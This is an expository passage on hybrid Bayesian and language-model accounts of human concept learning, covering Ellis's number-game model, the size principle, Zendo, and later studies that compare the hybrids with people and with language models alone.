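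The basic sets in this language give about 5,350 expressions, about as many as there are hypotheses on Tenenbaum's list. Combining them in pairs gives more than 28 million expressions, though many describe the same set. Tenenbaum's model can calculate the posterior for every hypothesis on its list, but no model can do this for a language that allows programs of any length. A richer language covers more concepts but makes them harder to find. Earlier systems dealt with this by using a purpose-built language for each task, along with hand-designed search methods or a lot of computing power.

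Bayesian program-induction models apply the size principle through the likelihood. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023), for example, each hypothesis is a program that generates visual figures. The size of a hypothesis is the number of different figures its program can produce, and the likelihood is inversely proportional to that number. The full set of programs is too large to use, so the model keeps the best 200 for each set of examples.

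### Ellis's model, step by step

Ellis replaced the purpose-built language with English. His model can be followed on one of Tenenbaum's original sets, 16, 8, 2 and 64.

First, a language model proposes concepts. The prompt gives four sample concepts, such as "The number is even" and "The number is between 30 and 45". It then lists 16, 8, 2 and 64 as random examples of a different concept and ends with the unfinished sentence "The number is". Ellis sampled up to about 100 completions from Codex (code-davinci-002), a since-superseded OpenAI model trained on source code, and removed the duplicates.

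Next, Codex translates each phrase into a line of Python that tests whether a number belongs to the concept. Running this code on every number from 1 to 100 gives the concept's members and therefore its size.

Each phrase also needs a prior probability, which Ellis computed in two ways. The pretrained prior is the probability that CodeGen, a small open language model, gives to the phrase. For the tuned prior, another network converts the phrase into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and the model takes a weighted sum of them, with weights fitted to people's ratings.

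The likelihood of an example X under a concept C is

p(X | C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if X is in C, and ε/100 otherwise.

Here ε (epsilon) is the chance that an example is a random number from 1 to 100. The first term contains the size principle. Bazigaran and Sohn later used the same mixture in their fixed-hypothesis model, with 1 − α in place of ε.

Finally, the model uses Bayes' rule to give each candidate a weight (its posterior probability) and judges new numbers by hypothesis averaging.

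The table applies this formula to five candidates, with ε = 0.01. The candidates and their priors are made up for illustration. The last column instead uses the 1-or-0 likelihood of weak sampling.

| Candidate | Members | Relative prior | Weight with Ellis's likelihood | Weight with a 1-or-0 likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A power of 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Even | 50 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.50 |
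| Less than 70 | 69 | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 16, 8, 2 or 64 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| A square | 10 | 5 | almost 0 | 0 |

With Ellis's likelihood, 32 has a 0.98 probability of belonging to the concept and 24 has a 0.0009 probability. With the 1-or-0 likelihood, 32 is practically certain to belong and 24 has a 0.75 probability. The language model contributes the same candidates in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the likelihood formula.

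Ellis also made two adjustments to the output. One is a temperature T, which raises each weight to the power 1/T before rescaling. A T of 2 would increase the probability of 24 in this example from 0.0009 to 0.03. The other is a Platt transform, which converts the model's probabilities to the scale of people's ratings:

adjusted log odds = a × log odds + b

The values of a and b come from fitting the ratings. Ellis used this transform because people had answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

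### How well the hybrid fits people

The human data were ratings for eight sets of examples, averaged over the eight people in Tenenbaum's experiment. With the pretrained prior, the hybrid fitted these ratings fairly well after 50 to 100 proposals. With the tuned prior, it accounted for 95% of the variance in held-out ratings after 100 proposals. Ellis suggests that a single person might need only a couple of dozen proposals, since the ratings average over eight people. By comparison, Tenenbaum's model evaluates more than 5,000 hypotheses for every set.

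Ellis asked GPT-4 directly, showing it the same four sample concepts, then the examples, and asking for a yes or no about one new number. Ellis took ten answers per question and fitted a Platt transform to the share that were yes, but GPT-4's judgments were still very different from people's. A general lean towards yes or no can't fully explain the difference, because the transform can correct for it. But the transform can't restore small differences in probability that ten answers miss. Ellis points out that GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60.

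DreamCoder also matched people's ratings less closely than Ellis's model, although it considered about 10,000 hypotheses per set and had trained on about 100,000 synthetic concepts. It found good programs for all eight sets, so failed searches can't explain the difference. Ellis attributes the difference partly to English being a better representation and partly to having fitted his own model's parameters directly to people's ratings. That direct fitting makes the comparison somewhat unfair to DreamCoder.

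Other versions of the hybrid show which parts mattered:

- Writing hypotheses in Python instead of English made the fit significantly worse, even with a tuned prior.
- Proposing concepts without looking at the examples gave a poor fit, because random guesses rarely include the right concept.
- Llama 2 70B, an open model, worked as well as Codex for translating concepts into code. Its proposals gave a worse fit when there were few of them, but nearly caught up with more samples.

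The tuned prior's very close fit calls for some caution, because tuning involves about 400 parameters and there are only about 240 ratings (eight sets with 30 test numbers each). Ellis held out each rating when predicting it, but apparently not the other ratings for the same set. For the set 16, 8, 2 and 64, the model could therefore use people's ratings of the number 4 to predict their rating of 32. The pretrained prior has only a few fitted parameters, so its fit, though less close, is probably better evidence that the general approach works.

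Results on a larger dataset are less favourable to tuned priors, at least for a fixed list of hypotheses. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* used answers collected by Bigelow and Piantadosi, and tested each model on 51 example sets that were not used to fit it.

| Model | Correlation with people's yes-rates |
| --- | --- |
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 |
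| The same, with a separately fitted prior for each hypothesis | 0.67 |
| The same, with fitted priors and unrestricted likelihoods | 0.78 |
| Neural network trained to imitate the Bayesian model, then tuned on people's answers | 0.81 |

Fitting more than 5,000 priors barely improved the predictions. Removing all restrictions on the likelihoods helped much more, but the size principle was only one of those restrictions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropping it.

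One of the held-out sets was 66 and 78. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a posterior probability of 0.53. That rule has 16 members and "even numbers" has 50, so two examples favour it by a factor of about 10. People mostly missed the rule or didn't find it convincing. A model that considers only a limited number of proposals might behave more like people, because it can't give weight to a rule it never proposes. Ellis's sets hardly test this, since their rules (powers of 2, multiples of 10 and squares) come to mind easily.

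### Who supplies the size principle?

In this hybrid, Ellis built in the size principle by writing |C| into the likelihood. The language model only proposes the hypotheses and translates them into code. The good fit shows that Codex can propose the right concepts after seeing a few examples, but it doesn't show that Codex, or any other language model, would weigh those concepts by size.

By contrast, Padmanabhan and colleagues used a knowledge prompt that gives a model the properties from which it can form hypotheses, but the model has to weigh those hypotheses itself.

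Ellis's comparisons don't show how much the size principle contributed to the hybrid's success, because none of them tested the hybrid without it. A high fitted temperature could have weakened the principle's effect, but no positive temperature could have reversed the preference for small sets.

The method also largely removes any bias Codex has toward particular concepts. Suppose Codex completes the sentence with "a power of 2" 90 times out of 100 and with "even" only once. Ellis removes duplicates, so each phrase counts once. The standard alternative, importance sampling, cancels the bias by dividing each candidate's weight by the probability that Codex would propose it. It fit slightly worse, accounting for 90% of the variance. A little of the bias can remain after duplicates are removed, because different wordings of the same concept, such as "a power of 2" and "an integer power of 2",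 can count as separate candidates.

The discarded information would make a good test of the size principle. Researchers could access the probability Codex gave each completion, so they could have compared the probabilities of "a power of 2" and "even" after one, two, three and four examples. If Codex proposed concepts in proportion to their posterior probability under strong sampling, the ratio of the first probability to the second should grow about sevenfold with each new power of 2.

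A hybrid can also outperform a language model on tasks that don't involve the size principle. In Ellis's second experiment, the data came from 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue shape". In each round, they saw one to five shapes, picked the ones they thought belonged to the concept, and then found out which ones did. The likelihood measures how well a rule predicts these labels and doesn't depend on the size of the concept. Older examples count for less.

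With GPT-4 proposing the rules, the hybrid explained 81% of the variance in people's answers, far more than GPT-4 did alone. It was also more accurate than GPT-4 and came within 3% of human accuracy. Generating explicit rules and checking them against every example may be enough to give a hybrid its advantage, so when a hybrid beats the language model alone in the number game, we can't conclude that the language model lacks the size principle.

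This experiment also shows why an open-ended language is useful. Ellis compared the hybrid with a conventional program-induction model that had 28 building blocks designed for these concepts and made roughly a billion search steps. The conventional model fitted people's responses slightly less well than the hybrid did. It also couldn't express two new concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", which 16 new participants learned quickly. The hybrid learned the first after two rounds and the second after six, though people needed only three rounds for the second.

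### Zendo

In Zendo, players choose most of the examples themselves, whereas in the number game someone else supplies them. Each Zendo game has a hidden rule about scenes made of coloured blocks, for example that most of the blocks are red. The player sees one scene that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each one follows it. The player then judges eight test scenes, half of which follow the rule.

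*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) extended Ellis's approach to this game. The hybrid keeps a small pool of candidate rules in English, with a prior that favours rules with fewer words. After each result, GPT-4 Turbo revises the rules that fit worst, and the hybrid then recalculates the weight of each rule. GPT-4 Turbo also suggests several possible next scenes, and the hybrid picks the one whose result should best distinguish between the remaining rules.

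The likelihood is the probability of the result given the scene. This is right when players build the scenes themselves, because positive results from self-chosen examples are no evidence for a narrow rule. But if the game draws the first scene at random from all the scenes that follow the rule, that scene should give a narrow rule some extra likelihood, which the formula leaves out.

One version of the hybrid used hard rules, which a single contradictory result eliminates. The other used fuzzy rules, which hold only most of the time, so a contradiction only lowers a rule's weight. The table compares both versions with people and with a language model that played the game directly. The last column shows how well each model's accuracy matched people's across the ten rules, with separate scores for test scenes that followed the rule and those that didn't.

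| Player | Correct answers out of 8 | Variance in human accuracy explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 5.26 | |
| Language model alone | 4.60 | 25% |
| Hybrid with fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 57% |
| Hybrid with hard rules | 6.55 | 10% |

Guessing would give 4 correct answers, so the language model alone did only slightly better than chance. The hard-rule hybrid played best but was among the least humanlike. Weighing the rules and revising them during the game both mattered. A fuzzy version that processed all the results at once got 4.57 answers right and explained 5% of the variance in human accuracy.

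GPT-4 Turbo was good at proposing and revising rules, but its suggestions for experiments didn't consistently beat random ones. This weakness matters less in a hybrid model because the probabilistic part makes the final choice. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one might do much better on its own.

### Children opening boxes

In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 100 children aged 7 to 10 who had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. An adult had taught them that each key opens the box of the same colour, but the number on a key actually had to match the number of shapes on the box. Sixty-six percent of the children opened every box, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes.

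Again, the likelihood doesn't depend on the size of a hypothesis. If a hypothesis predicts that a key will open a box, the probability of success is ρ (rho), the child's estimate of how reliable the keys are. Otherwise, it is 0. When a key works, hypotheses that predicted it keep their relative odds, however many other keys each would allow. Broad hypotheses lose weight through failed attempts instead. If ρ is 0.7, for example, a failure multiplies the odds of a hypothesis that predicted success by 0.3, relative to one that predicted failure.

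The model that best explained the children's behaviour treated each hypothesis as a list of which keys open which boxes, allowed for unreliable keys and could generate new lists during the task. It didn't use a language model. It ended up with the true rule in about 20% of its simulations, close to the children's 15%. In the others, it often had a separate answer for each box and no general rule. This resembles a learner in the number game who accepts only the examples, although here that approach still opens all the boxes.

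In a second version, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the hypotheses as Python programs. The GPT-5.2 version started with the misleading colour rule, as the children did, and gradually reached the true one. DeepSeek V3.2 failed to find the true rule even with a full description of the boxes. Qin and colleagues use these hybrids to see what form generated hypotheses can take, and don't present them as models of how children think.

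GPT-5.2 completed the task even when it kept only one hypothesis at a time. With only one hypothesis, there are no alternatives to weigh, so most of the Bayesian part of the hybrid is unused. Stronger language models may therefore need the Bayesian part less, at least in tasks like this one.

The bare language models opened all the boxes in fewer than 15 attempts, whereas some children needed as many as 70. But the models had reliable keys and a complete description of the boxes, and the children had neither. The prompt also asked the models only for actions, so the results don't show whether the models had found a rule they could apply to new boxes.

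### Numbers in a misleading order

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hybrid on several tasks, mostly with GPT-4. They avoided reasoning models because they consider an ordinary language model closer to the quick associations that give people their first ideas.

One task was to learn 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals per step, the hybrid predicted which procedures people find hard far better than an earlier symbolic system with 500,000. GPT-4 alone did not solve the problems well or match people. The likelihood in this task depends on whether a program gives the right output for each input, and the inputs carry no information about the size of a concept. In Zendo, people were more accurate on scenes that broke the rule than on scenes that followed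 it. The hybrid showed the same difference, but the language model alone did not.

The most relevant task was a version of the number game in which the examples arrive one at a time. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick with it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on "multiples of 3" and ignore the exception. An exact Bayesian learner would give the same final answer for both orders, with or without the size principle.

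The hybrid reproduced this effect because it keeps a limited pool of hypotheses and bases new ones on the old. It matched people better than a symbolic model built for the experiment by Thaker and colleagues. When people had to memorise other numbers during the task, their early guesses influenced them more, and reducing the hybrid's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had a similar effect.

The likelihood printed for this task doesn't include the size principle, even though all the examples are positive. An example contributes (1 − θ)/T if it fits the hypothesis and θ/T if it doesn't, where θ is the chance that an example is mislabelled and T is the number of examples. T is the same for every hypothesis, so an example that fits both a small and a large hypothesis doesn't favour the small one. The prior favours descriptions with fewer words.

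After all seven numbers, an exact learner using this formula would reach the strange conclusion that "any number" is more probable than "multiples of 3", because "multiples of 3" has one exception, while "any number" has none and is one word shorter. With a θ of 0.01, the starting value that Piriyakulkij and colleagues used, "any number" would be about 270 times as probable. Ellis's size-based likelihood, with an ε of 0.01 and the same prior, would instead favour "multiples of 3" by 2.7 to 1.

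The hybrid nevertheless behaved much like people. If the formula is printed correctly, the most likely reason is that GPT-4 rarely proposes anything as loose as "any number". The language model's proposals would then keep the guesses narrow, whereas in Ellis's model the likelihood does this. That would not be enough to show that GPT-4 follows the size principle, because a model can propose only fairly specific rules without preferring the smaller ones more strongly as examples accumulate. Recording how often GPT-4 proposes each rule after each new number would show whether its preference for smaller rules strengthens.
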